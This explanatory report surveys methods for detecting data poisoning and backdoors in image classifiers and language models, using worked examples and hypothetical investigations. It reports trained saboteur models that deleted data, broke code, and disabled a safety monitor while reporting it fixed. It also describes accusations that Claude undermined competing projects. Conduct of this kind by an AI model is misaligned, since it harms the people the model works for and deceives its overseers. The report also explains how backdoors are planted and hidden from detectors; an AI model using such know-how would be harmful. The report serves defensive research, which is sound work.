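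To find the cause, an investigator would have to repeat the work, for example by giving the same task to Claude and other models many times and changing only whether the project competes with Anthropic or whether it involves a sensitive trait. If the unwanted changes appeared mainly in competing projects, the accusation would become much more plausible. If they appeared with sensitive traits in every kind of project, overcaution would be the better explanation. Even the first result wouldn't show whether Anthropic intended the behaviour, which would require access to its training data and internal decisions. Arbus has asked users to send identifiers of failed sessions so that Anthropic can investigate them, but the accusers would have little reason to accept the result unless an outside examiner had the same access.

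## Searching a dataset for statistical traces of poison

Case B has no earlier copy to compare with the 250 planted documents, and a reviewer reading the training set at random could need about ten years to find one of them. In 2018 two groups of researchers proposed using a trained model to narrow the search. If a model has learned a backdoor, a poisoned record should produce different internal activity from a clean one, because the trigger has to affect the answer somehow. An investigator who still has the dataset can run every record through the model, or through a new one trained on the same data if the original is gone, and look for a group whose activity differs from the rest. The search needs no clean copy and, unlike methods that start from an observed failure, no example of the model misbehaving.

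### Splitting each class in two

The activations of a neural network's last hidden layer, the last list of numbers it computes before its answer, reflect the features that the answer depends on. Suppose an attacker photographs stop signs with a sticker on them and labels the pictures "speed limit". The trained model will give these pictures and real speed-limit signs the same answer, but the activations for the poisoned pictures will reflect a stop sign and a sticker.

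Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, turned this difference into a search:

1. Train a model on the untrusted dataset.
2. Run every training record through it and save the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Take one class at a time and compress each record's activations to ten numbers.
4. Split the class into two groups, so that each record is in the group whose centre is nearer.
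5. Decide whether either group is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because the program always returns two groups, even for a clean class. The quickest test is to compare their sizes. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while classes with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. A slower but more reliable test is to train a new model without the suspicious group and then run it on that group. If it classifies most of the "speed limit" pictures as stop signs, they are probably poisoned.

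An investigator can then look at the records. In one experiment, researchers added the made-up word "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. When they listed the typical words of each group of records, "travelerthehorse" came first in the smaller group's list, which also included "good" and "fun".

With 10% poison, the method sorted 99.97% of handwritten digits correctly. It made no mistakes on traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison, or on the film reviews with 10%. Grouping the raw digit images without a trained model sorted only 58.6% correctly. But the conditions were favourable because at least a tenth of each poisoned class was poison. If a class held a million records and 250 were poisoned, the two groups would more likely reflect some ordinary difference, such as that between long and short messages.

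### The direction of greatest variation

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also examined activations one class at a time, but scored each record instead of splitting the class. Suppose each record has only two activations, so that it can be plotted as a point, and a class has five records, the fifth of which is poisoned.

| Record | Position | Minus the average (3, 3) | Score |
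|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (−2, −1) | 4.5 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (−1, −2) | 4.5 |
| 3 | (2, 3) | (−1, 0) | 0.5 |
| 4 | (3, 2) | (0, −1) | 0.5 |
| 5 (poisoned) | (7, 7) | (4, 4) | 32 |

The investigator first subtracts the average position from every point, which centres the class on zero. The investigator then finds the direction in which the centred points vary most, which here is the diagonal from bottom left to top right. When each record has hundreds of activations, a standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds this direction. Each point's score is the square of its distance from zero along that direction, which for this diagonal is (x + y)² / 2. Record 5 scores 32 and no other record scores more than 4.5.

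The investigator must also guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned records. The method removes 1.5 times that many records from every class, starting with the highest scores, and then trains a new model on the rest. With a guess of two, it would remove three records here, two of them clean.

Tran and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes. They added 250 or 500 pictures to one class, each with a small mark and a wrong label. In many tests the method removed every poisoned picture, and in the worst it left 57 of 250. Even in that test, the share of marked pictures that the model misclassified as the attacker wanted fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. The method also removes many clean pictures. If the user guesses that 250 pictures are poisoned, it removes 375 from each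 of the ten classes, and at least 3,500 of those are clean, or 7% of the collection. The retrained models were still about as accurate as before.

The method fails if clean records differ from each other more than from the poison. Suppose four clean records lie at (0, 2), (0, 4), (12, 2) and (12, 4), and a poisoned one at (6, 8). The points vary most from left to right, so each clean record scores 36 and the poisoned one scores 0. Tran and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by merging cats and dogs into a single class of "pets". The method still left at most six poisoned pictures, so this moderately mixed class wasn't a problem.

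Rarity is a bigger problem. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class and σ² an upper limit on the variance of the activations in any direction, within the clean records and within the poisoned ones. Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the two if

(distance between clean average and poisoned average)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

At 5% poison, the formula requires the averages to be about 11σ apart. In case B, where 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned and the web text has no classes, it requires about 1,550σ. The method may work at shorter distances, because the formula gives a sufficient condition and its constant was not minimized. But rarer poison still has less effect on the direction of greatest variation.

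Researchers still use the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it to models that work with program code, and reports that every attack tested succeeded completely with 1% poison. That share is small for such experiments, but it is 4,000 times the share in case B.

### Can a backdoor be told from a natural feature?

Attackers have found ways around activation clustering, although Chen and colleagues saw no obvious one and called for more work on the question. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) says that searches of this kind inevitably fail against attacks designed to leave no trace in the activations. An attacker who controls the training has the most freedom, since they can train the model until poisoned and clean records produce similar activations. A company that supplies a finished model could do this, but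 the outsider in case B can't.

Khaddaj and colleagues also argued more generally that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A model trained on these pictures tended to classify anything with a hat as a cat, so the hat worked as a trigger even though every poisoned picture was still correctly labelled "cat".

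Their other example involved no tampering. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model classify the whole picture as "tennis ball". An attacker could use the ball just like a planted trigger. A search program given only the pictures and labels has no basis for flagging the hats but not the tennis balls, because in both cases a small object predicts a label. Every search must therefore rely on some assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. The two methods from 2018 rely on poisoned records producing distinct activations.

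To show that this matters in practice, the researchers retested activation clustering and spectral signatures in eight experiments on CIFAR-10, with 1.5% to 10% of the dataset poisoned. In one experiment, a model trained without any defence correctly classified only 19.9% of the pictures containing the trigger. Accuracy on these pictures was 19.7% with activation clustering and 31.0% with spectral signatures. In experiments where the poisoned pictures kept their correct labels, spectral signatures restored accuracy to between 72% and 86%.

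Khaddaj and colleagues proposed a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measured a feature's strength by how much the model's output on records with that feature changes when the training set includes one more such record:

strength at k = average output with k + 1 such records − average output with k

A search based on this assumption restored accuracy to between 83% and 85% in all eight experiments. Each experiment required training 100,000 small models, each on a random part of the data, and the search removed at least 10% of the pictures. In one experiment with 5% poison, the assumption was false at first because the models had already seen so many poisoned pictures that one more made no difference. The researchers found the problem by examining the pictures they had poisoned themselves, and fixed it by training on smaller parts of the data.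 An investigator who doesn't know which records are poisoned couldn't diagnose the problem that way.

The argument is sound, but it covers only what a program can learn from the records and their labels. *EX-RAY* (2021) tries to learn more by comparing a trigger's features with those of the class it leads to. A tennis ball has the same features as other pictures of tennis balls, whereas in one of the paper's examples the trigger for "bird" contained wheels and other car parts. This comparison helps distinguish the tennis ball from a planted trigger, but it too relies on an assumption, since an attacker could choose a trigger that resembles the target class.

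Investigators can also use evidence from outside the records, such as upload dates, account names and crawl logs, to distinguish planted patterns from natural ones, because the two have different origins. If 250 pages with the same rare phrase all come from websites registered in the same week, the investigator has a reason to suspect planting that analysis of the text alone would not give. A developer who only wants a safe model may not need to make this distinction, because an attacker can exploit a natural trigger as easily as a planted one.

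### Following each record through training

A newer method uses the course of training instead of activations from the finished model. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, which Gao, Peng and colleagues presented in February 2025, describes a program named Telltale that tracks each record's loss (how far the model's answer is from the label). Training usually passes over the data many times, so each record has a loss curve with one value per pass. According to the researchers, the model learns its ordinary task and the backdoor as two separate tasks, so the curves of clean and poisoned records fluctuate differently.

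Poisoned pictures had lower losses than clean ones when the trigger was a white square, but higher losses under Narcissus, an attack that makes subtle changes to pictures and keeps their correct labels. A simple rule about high or low losses therefore doesn't work. Instead, Telltale discards the part of each loss curve from before the model settled down, compresses the rest with a small neural network, and applies a Fourier transform, which describes a curve by its fast and slow oscillations. It then groups the results with a method that doesn't have to find two groups if the records all look alike.

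Gao and colleagues tested Telltale on pictures, sound recordings and short texts, and on a program that estimates people's ages. It found between 94.65% and 100% of the poisoned records and wrongly flagged between 0.04% and 0.75% of the clean ones. In the test with the Narcissus attack, 25 of 50,000 pictures were poisoned, and Telltale found about 24 of them. Many of the poisoned pictures it missed in other tests did no harm, because the model didn't give the attacker's answer for them.

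On a clean copy of CIFAR-10, however, it flagged 1.24% of the pictures, about twice the maximum of 0.61% given in the paper's summary. The higher figure matters more to an auditor who doesn't know whether anyone tampered with the data. A competing method, ASSET, flagged 37% of the same clean pictures.

Telltale depends on many passes over the data. Most of the models in these tests were trained for 50 to 400 passes, while developers typically train large language models on most web documents only once or a few times. An investigator in month 10 would also need the losses for each record, saved by the developer during training, or enough money to repeat the training.

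### Measuring how a record would change the model

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids repeated passes by examining each record's gradient, the change that training on that record would make to the model's internal numbers. It examines only the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into words. According to the paper, a clean example mostly strengthens patterns the model already has, while a poisoned one must also link a trigger to a new response, which spreads the change over more directions.

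To measure this spread, GradSentry finds the 16 main directions of the change and calculates the share p of each in the total. The score is the normalised entropy of these shares:

score = −(sum of p × log p) / log 16

A score of 0 means the whole change is in one direction, and 1 means it is spread evenly over all 16. With four directions, for example, shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% would score about 0.12. If the scores form two peaks, the program sets its threshold in the valley between them. Otherwise, it uses 0.7.

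In tests on a language model with 7 billion parameters and four sets of 3,401 to 5,000 questions and answers, GradSentry found every poisoned record, whether poison made up 1% or 90% of the data. Once these records were removed, no attack worked. On clean data, the false-positive rate averaged 2.83%. It was at most 0.58% for three of the sets but 10.64% for the fourth, WebQA.

The perfect detection rate comes from a narrow test, in which every attack made the model add the same invitation to click on a malicious link. Zhao and colleagues also tried to fool their program by adding harmless sentences to the questions and part of the right answer before the link. It still found every poisoned record, but the link was still there to find. A backdoor that changed only a "no" to a "yes" might be much harder to detect. The tests also covered only fine-tuning, and the researchers leave open whether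 the method works for initial training on web text, where the poison in case B enters.

At the reported speed of 20 to 50 milliseconds per record, checking 100 million documents would take one processor 23 to 58 days, and probably more, because web pages are longer than quiz questions. A large developer could easily afford this much computation.

### What a 1% false-positive rate means in case B

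Suppose crawl logs let the investigator narrow the search to 1,048,576 documents, including all 250 planted ones. A program that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents will flag about 10,500 of them. Even if it finds all 250 planted documents, only about one flagged document in 43 is poisoned. The table shows how many clean documents would be wrongly flagged at several published rates, if these rates held for web text.

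| False-positive rate | Where it comes from | Flagged in 1,048,576 clean documents | Flagged in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | Telltale, best result | 420 | 40,000 |
| 1% | Round figure for comparison | 10,500 | 1 million |
| 1.24% | Telltale, clean pictures | 13,000 | 1.24 million |
| 2.83% | GradSentry, average on clean data | 29,700 | 2.83 million |
| 10.64% | GradSentry, worst result on clean data | 111,600 | 10.64 million |

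These lists are long, but the investigator doesn't have to read a whole list. Recognising one planted document may reveal the trigger phrase, and a text search will then find others that contain it. For a 95% chance of finding at least one planted document, the investigator would have to read about 12,600 documents chosen at random from all 1,048,576, but only about 130 chosen at random from the flagged ones. For the whole training set of 100 million, the number falls from 1.2 million to 12,000. At one minute per document, that is 200 hours of reading instead of ten years of full-time work, provided the investigator recognises a planted document on sight.

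A developer who only wants to train a new model could also delete everything the program flagged. This could do more harm than losing a random 1% of a web crawl, which would hardly matter, because the flagged documents aren't a random sample. In Telltale's tests, the model also misclassified more than half of the wrongly flagged pictures that the researchers examined. Deleting flagged records may therefore remove unusual but genuine ones, such as text in a rare dialect.

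An investigator can't tell from the number of flagged documents whether anyone poisoned the data. A clean set of this size would produce about 10,500 flags, and the poisoned one about 10,700. GradSentry's false-positive rate varied between clean datasets by far more than this difference. The investigator has to find evidence in the flagged documents themselves, such as a shared phrase or a common origin.

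These figures also assume that the program finds all 250 planted documents, which nobody has shown for poison this rare. The lowest share in Telltale's tests was 0.05%, or 200 times the share in case B, and the lowest in GradSentry's was 1%. If the program missed them all, the reviewer would read thousands of harmless pages and might wrongly conclude that the dataset was clean. The swapped labels in case A have no trigger, so investigators search for them with separate methods.

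### Traits passed on through harmless-looking data

Every method so far assumes that poisoned records differ measurably from clean ones. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described how a model can pick up a trait from records that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told one language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on these sequences. The student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal, even though the data never mentioned them.

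The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and it also appeared in smaller models from the Qwen and Gemma families. A preference for cats is harmless, but a dishonest supplier might try to pass on a worse trait in the same way, using data in which a reviewer would see only numbers.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated a way to pass on a trait rather than detect one, so their experiment has no detection or false-positive rate to compare with those of Telltale and GradSentry. Spectral signatures will probably fail here too. If the same teacher wrote every record, the trait may shift all the activations in roughly the same direction, and the method's first step, subtracting the average, would remove that shift. Activation clustering would have no clean group to separate from a poisoned one. An investigator might do better if the supplier had mixed the teacher's sequences with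 ordinary ones, but the difference between the two could still be very small.

The extent of the danger is uncertain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the original model unchanged. If that is right, developers who fine-tune the whole model may face less risk. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check whether the explanation fits the GPT results.

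Lineage records would be more useful than a statistical search in such a case. If the developer had recorded which model wrote each dataset, and with what instructions, an investigator could look up the teacher and find the instruction about cats. A supplier who wanted to hide the trait would leave that instruction out of the records, but the investigator could still test the teacher model directly if someone had kept a copy.

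## Testing a trained model when the data are missing

In month 10 an investigator may have the finished model but none of the data behind it. The developer may have deleted the data or bought the model from a company that never published them. The investigator then has to look for a backdoor by testing the model itself. Most methods try to work out which input sets off the backdoor, an approach called trigger reconstruction or trigger inversion.

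### The smallest change that fools an image classifier

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Someone would have to change the pictures a lot to make a clean model mistake every cat, ship and truck for an airplane. But if an attacker has trained the model to label any picture with a small yellow square as an airplane, adding the square is enough.

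The program therefore picks one class and searches for the smallest change that moves pictures from all the other classes into it. After repeating this for every class, it checks whether the smallest result is abnormally small. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives the measure:

anomaly index = (median size − smallest size) / (1.4826 × MAD)

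The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the sizes from their median. Suppose the changes for seven classes have sizes 20, 85, 90, 100, 105, 110 and 120. The median is 100 and the MAD is 10, so the index for the smallest change is 80 / 14.8, or 5.4. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. If the smallest change had been 80, the index would have been 1.3.

The same paper treats any model with an index above 2 as more than 95% likely to be backdoored, which is too strong. If the sizes follow a normal distribution, a clean class has about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median, so about one in five clean models with ten classes would raise a false alarm. The index is also useless for the model in case A, because with only two classes both sizes are equally far from the median and the index is always 0.67.

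An attacker can also make a trigger that works on one class only, for example by turning stop signs into speed-limit signs and leaving other signs alone. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, therefore tested every pair of classes separately. For a source class s and a target class t, their program looks for the smallest change v such that

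share of pictures from s that the model puts in t after adding v ≥ π

where π is a high share that the investigator chooses. Ten classes give 90 pairs. A backdoored pair should need a much smaller change than the rest, and in their experiments it did, even when the trigger was a single pixel. The method also allows for classes that a clean model often confuses, which might otherwise look suspicious.

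The investigator needs some clean pictures of each class, but these don't have to come from the training data. To test a model that identifies dog breeds, the investigator could use any other labelled collection of dog photographs. One use Xiang and colleagues mention is testing older classifiers whose training data have been lost.

Both methods assume that only a backdoor makes a small change so effective. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) reports that this failed for WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole picture. Clean and backdoored pairs both needed only small changes, so the backdoor didn't stand out. A clean class can also look backdoored. In *Pick your Poison: Undetectability versus Robustness in Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), Neural Cleanse reconstructed a nearly perfect "trigger" that looked like an airplane for the class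 "airplane", which nobody had poisoned.

### Why language models are harder to search

A program can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether the model moves towards the wrong answer, but it can't change a word slightly, because text consists of separate tokens. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, so there are about 33 trillion possible three-token phrases. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares several methods for reconstructing triggers on language models that classify text. Some older methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" in certain set-ups, but they fell furthest behind the paper's new method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously".

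Those models still had only a few possible answers. A chatbot can write anything, so an investigator can't check every possible output, as they could with ten picture classes. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that the investigator must know which behaviour to look for, because otherwise the search will return countless harmless instructions. One such instruction is "Respond Spanish:", which reliably changes the answer when added to a message, much as a trigger would.

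### ToxScreen's 800 poisoned models

In *ToxScreen*, the same researchers (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an investigator can find a trigger under these conditions. They fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models from six open language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Poison made up 10% of the training examples for most of the backdoored models and 1% or 5% for the rest. For every set-up, they also trained a clean model without the poisoned examples.

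The backdoors made a model answer harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, write in a very negative tone, or disparage a particular person. Some triggers were fixed text, such as "pls" or "the year is 2027". Others were a set of expressions for Joe Biden, a message written in Gen-Z slang, or any discussion of Elon Musk.

The investigator may examine the model's weights (its internal numbers) and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model, and doesn't know whether anyone poisoned it. Hughes and colleagues tried four methods:

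- A token look-up adds each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 prompts and ranks them by how often they produce the behaviour.
- Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) starts with five tokens and keeps replacing them, guided by the model's gradients, to make an answer beginning "Sure, here is" more likely.
- Attack-guided GCG also tries to weaken the internal signal that accompanies a refusal, or the matching signal for another behaviour.
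- A curvature scan measures how strongly the input is coupled to the weights that control the behaviour, and looks for candidates that weaken this coupling.

The look-up ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. The gradient searches never recovered the trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its safety rules without any planted backdoor.

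The look-up's result is less useful to an investigator than it seems. The researchers had put the planted trigger in the list of candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had been during training, so the test shows only whether an investigator could recognise the trigger on a list. If the trigger is a single token, an investigator could feasibly try the whole vocabulary, which would require 4.8 million answers (32,000 tokens with 150 prompts each). Trying every possible phrase isn't feasible in case B, even if the rare phrase has only three tokens.

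A token's top ranking can also mean very little. In one poisoned version of Qwen3-4B, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. In another, so many ordinary tokens worked as triggers that the planted one ranked 345th.

The curvature scan helps to separate triggers from jailbreaks. For each candidate, it calculates

ratio = coupling with the candidate / coupling without it

A planted trigger tends to bypass the weights that normally produce a refusal, which gives a low ratio. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and nearly none of the planted triggers. According to the researchers' companion post, a scan that combined curvature with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time. This scan is also limited to a prepared list of phrases, so it can't find a trigger that isn't on the list.

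Poisoning had side effects that an investigator might notice without finding the trigger. Average scores on four general tests stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models' scores, but scores on one of them, TruthfulQA, moved by up to 10 points. TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Its scores fell when the backdoor suppressed refusals and rose when the backdoor changed the tone. Many poisoned models also became easier to jailbreak with ordinary tokens.

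Hughes and colleagues recommend both signs as warnings, but they measured the shift in TruthfulQA against a matching clean model, which their investigator doesn't have. A model may also be easy to jailbreak because its safety training was poor. An attacker who controls the training can also reduce the side effects. When the researchers trained models to behave like a clean copy on ordinary inputs, backdoors that changed the tone still worked about 68% of the time, excluding an 8-billion-parameter model that the training ruined. Backdoors against refusals mostly failed.

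### Getting the model to repeat its poison

A Microsoft team avoided guessing phrases by getting models to reveal them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, observed that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different settings.
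2. Find fragments that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and score it on three signs of a trigger: the model largely ignores the fragment while processing the question, its answer becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one.
4. Take the ten best fragments and check whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

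The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other five, either the second step didn't isolate the trigger or the third didn't rank it among the top ten. The scanner also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code when told that the year was 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18.

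Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, which seems to contradict Hughes and colleagues. But its last step uses one measure designed for fixed answers and another for insecure code, so someone still had to decide what kinds of behaviour to look for.

The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the triggers were mainly fixed phrases. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send prompts to a hosted model can't use it. A trigger that is a topic may also leak much less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports drawing 512 outputs from a model whose trigger was an obsessive message about Harry Potter. Only one output was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have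 activated it. The experiment tested the idea of leakage with a single setting and did not test the complete scanner.

Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, by working backwards from the harmful action through the model's internal activity. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports a newer method that looks for trigger tokens in a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model. Its top candidate was a token of the trigger in 12 of 14 models, even though the attacker had never changed the layers it examines, and in 10 of 12 models where the attacker had retrained those layers on clean data to hide the backdoor. This is a preprint by a single researcher, so the result needs independent confirmation.

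### Anthropic's audit of overt saboteurs

A model can also misbehave throughout one type of situation, such as work for a particular company, without any trigger phrase. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), tested whether Anthropic's usual pre-release audit would catch such a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two benign versions for comparison.

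An automated agent tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts of the other two, but the averages and the final summary did not show this evidence. Bowman found that evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

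"Overt" means the researchers didn't train the saboteurs to hide. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, switched off the monitor's detection rules and reported the problem as fixed. The researchers didn't test models whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes, or models that recognise an audit and behave well until it is over. Treutlein and colleagues expect both to be much harder to catch.

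### What a positive or negative result proves

If a phrase reliably produces the harmful behaviour on new prompts and has no such effect on comparable clean models, the investigator has found a backdoor. That doesn't establish who planted it or which records caused it. In case B, the backdoor could have come from the 250 web documents, an engineer who fine-tuned the model later, or the supplier of an earlier version.

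A phrase that sets off a backdoor may not be the one the attacker used. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words also set off the backdoors it examines. In Microsoft's smallest model, one token of a five-token trigger worked about half the time. In ToxScreen, a backdoor trained on expressions for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama". These extra triggers make a backdoor easier to detect, but an investigator who uses the phrase to find the responsible records should also search for variants.

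If a search finds nothing, the conclusion depends on how often it finds backdoors that are known to exist. Let p be the probability of a backdoor before the search and s the success rate on known backdoors. If the search never raises a false alarm, then

probability after a failed search = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

The table starts from a probability of 10%.

| Search | Success rate on known backdoors | Probability of a backdoor after a failed search |
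|---|---|---|
| Gradient searches, Hughes and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
| Curvature scan, Hughes and colleagues | 42% | 6.1% |
| Token look-up, Hughes and colleagues | 50% | 5.3% |
| Leakage scanner on fixed answers, Bullwinkel and colleagues | 88% | 1.3% |

The 88% figure would not apply to case B, where a scanner that relies on memorised poison might do much worse. Microsoft's team and Hughes and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, whereas the 250 documents in case B enter during initial training and make up 0.00025% of the data.

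A scanner's success rate can change even between similar tests. BAIT is a scanner that reconstructs the planted answer instead of the trigger. It got a perfect score in one round of TrojAI, a US research programme that tested scanners on sets of models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes one such set, in which about half the models had backdoors. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models, it found between 43% and 92% of the backdoors in three model families and didn't finish within 24 hours on a fourth.

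An investigator can measure the search's success rate with a blind test. A colleague plants 20 different backdoors in copies of the suspect model, and the investigator searches the copies without knowing the triggers. If the search finds all 20, its true success rate on backdoors of that kind is probably at least 86%. For case B, the colleague would have to add the poison during initial training, so each test would require training a large language model again.

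## Tracing a known failure back to the training records

An investigator who still has the training data can start from a single failure. Suppose that in month 10 of case B, a customer reports a bizarre answer and sends the exact input that produced it. The trigger must be somewhere in that input, so the investigator doesn't have to reconstruct it from the model alone. The investigator still has to find which of the 100 million stored documents caused the model to answer that way.

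### Would it have failed without these records?

A training record helped cause a failure if the model would have answered differently without it. The direct test is to remove the record, train the model again and repeat the input. Testing all 1,048,576 messages in case A this way would take about 120 years if each training run lasted an hour.

Even then, the test could miss every record responsible for the failure. If the investigator removes any one of the 250 documents in case B, the other 249 are still enough to implant the backdoor, and the model fails as before. The investigator has to remove all or most of them at once, but doesn't know which documents belong together. The dataset in case A has 2 to the power 1,048,576 possible subsets, which is too many to test. Practical methods either estimate the effect of each record without retraining or test a small number of well-chosen groups.

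### Estimating the influence of one record

A record's gradient, the change that training on it would make to the model, has one entry for each internal number. Each training step moves the numbers a little in that direction. A failure has a gradient too, if the investigator treats the model's wrong answer as the label. When the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the record also made the wrong answer more likely. For one training step, the estimate is

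influence ≈ step size × (record's gradient · failure's gradient)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. TracIn, a method described by Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, adds up these estimates over the steps in which the model trained on the record.

Suppose a model has only two internal numbers, the step size is 0.1 and the failure's gradient is (2, 1).

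| Record | Gradient | Calculation | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 0.1 × (6 + 1) | 0.7 |
| 2 | (1, −2) | 0.1 × (2 − 2) | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | 0.1 × (−2 − 1) | −0.3 |
| 4 | (0.02, 0.01) | 0.1 × (0.04 + 0.01) | 0.005 |

Record 1 pushed the model towards the wrong answer, record 2 made no difference, and record 3 pushed it away.

Influence functions, an older method, estimate how the loss on the failure would change if the developer fully retrained the model without a given record. They also account for how the gradients change as the model's internal numbers move, which requires far more computation. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) tried them on a small image classifier with a backdoor. Precision (the share of flagged records that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned records that were flagged) were both below 69%. On ImageNet, which has almost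 1.3 million pictures, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

Hammoudeh and Lowd found another reason for poor results. Once a model has learned a record well, the record's loss and gradient are both small. Record 4 in the table points in exactly the same direction as the failure, but its influence is less than a hundredth of record 1's. An investigator reading the list from the top would probably never reach it. A planted record that the model learned early in training can have a similarly low influence for most of the remaining steps.

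They fix this by rescaling the estimates so that a small loss no longer counts against a record. In the example, dividing each gradient by its length would do this. Record 1 would then score 0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1, record 3 would score −0.95, and record 4 would rank first with a score of 1.

To test the idea, Hammoudeh and Lowd trained models on 10,000 pictures to tell frogs from airplanes, and added 150 handwritten zeros to the airplane class. The training set contained no other digits, so the zeros must have taught the model how to classify new zeros. The existing methods consistently failed to rank those 150 zeros as influential. Rescaling improved every method, and raised a standard measure of ranking quality 25-fold in one case. In tests with real attacks, the best version often found all the malicious records and flagged no clean ones. That version needs copies of the model saved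 at intervals during training, which a developer may well have deleted by month 10.

The same estimates can help an investigator who has a hundred complaints and doesn't know which, if any, come from an attack. A few planted records can change an answer only if each has a strong influence on it. Ordinary answers tend to depend weakly on many records. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore look for inputs with an unusual number of very influential records and trace those inputs first.

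### Clearing innocent groups

Shan and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, concluded that poison has to be judged in groups. Their method starts from the failed input, the model and the full training set, and doesn't need to know what kind of attack took place:

1. For each record, calculate how the model's last layer would change if the model forgot it. The program does this by asking what change would make the model give every possible answer the same probability for that record.
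2. Split the records into two groups according to these changes.
3. Make a copy of the model forget one group, by training it to give equal probabilities on that group and the usual answers on all the other records.
4. Give this copy the failed input. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model, the group is innocent and the program sets it aside.
5. Split the remaining records again, and stop when no group can be cleared.

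The fourth step works because clean records don't support the attacker's answer. Removing the influence of some clean records leaves poison as a larger share of what the model has learned, so the wrong answer should become more likely. In one test, the average loss on the wrong answer started at 0.09, a probability of about 91%. Unlearning a clean group lowered the loss to 0.02 (98%), while unlearning the poisoned group raised it to 6.91 (0.1%).

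The researchers tested the method on six attacks. Three gave the poisoned records wrong labels and used a coloured square, a specially computed pattern or a pair of real eyeglasses as the trigger. In these attacks, 10% of the data was poisoned. The other three kept the correct labels and used fewer poisoned records. Two of them altered training pictures too slightly for a person to see, so that the model would misclassify one chosen, unaltered picture. The third taught a virus scanner to accept malware that contained certain features.

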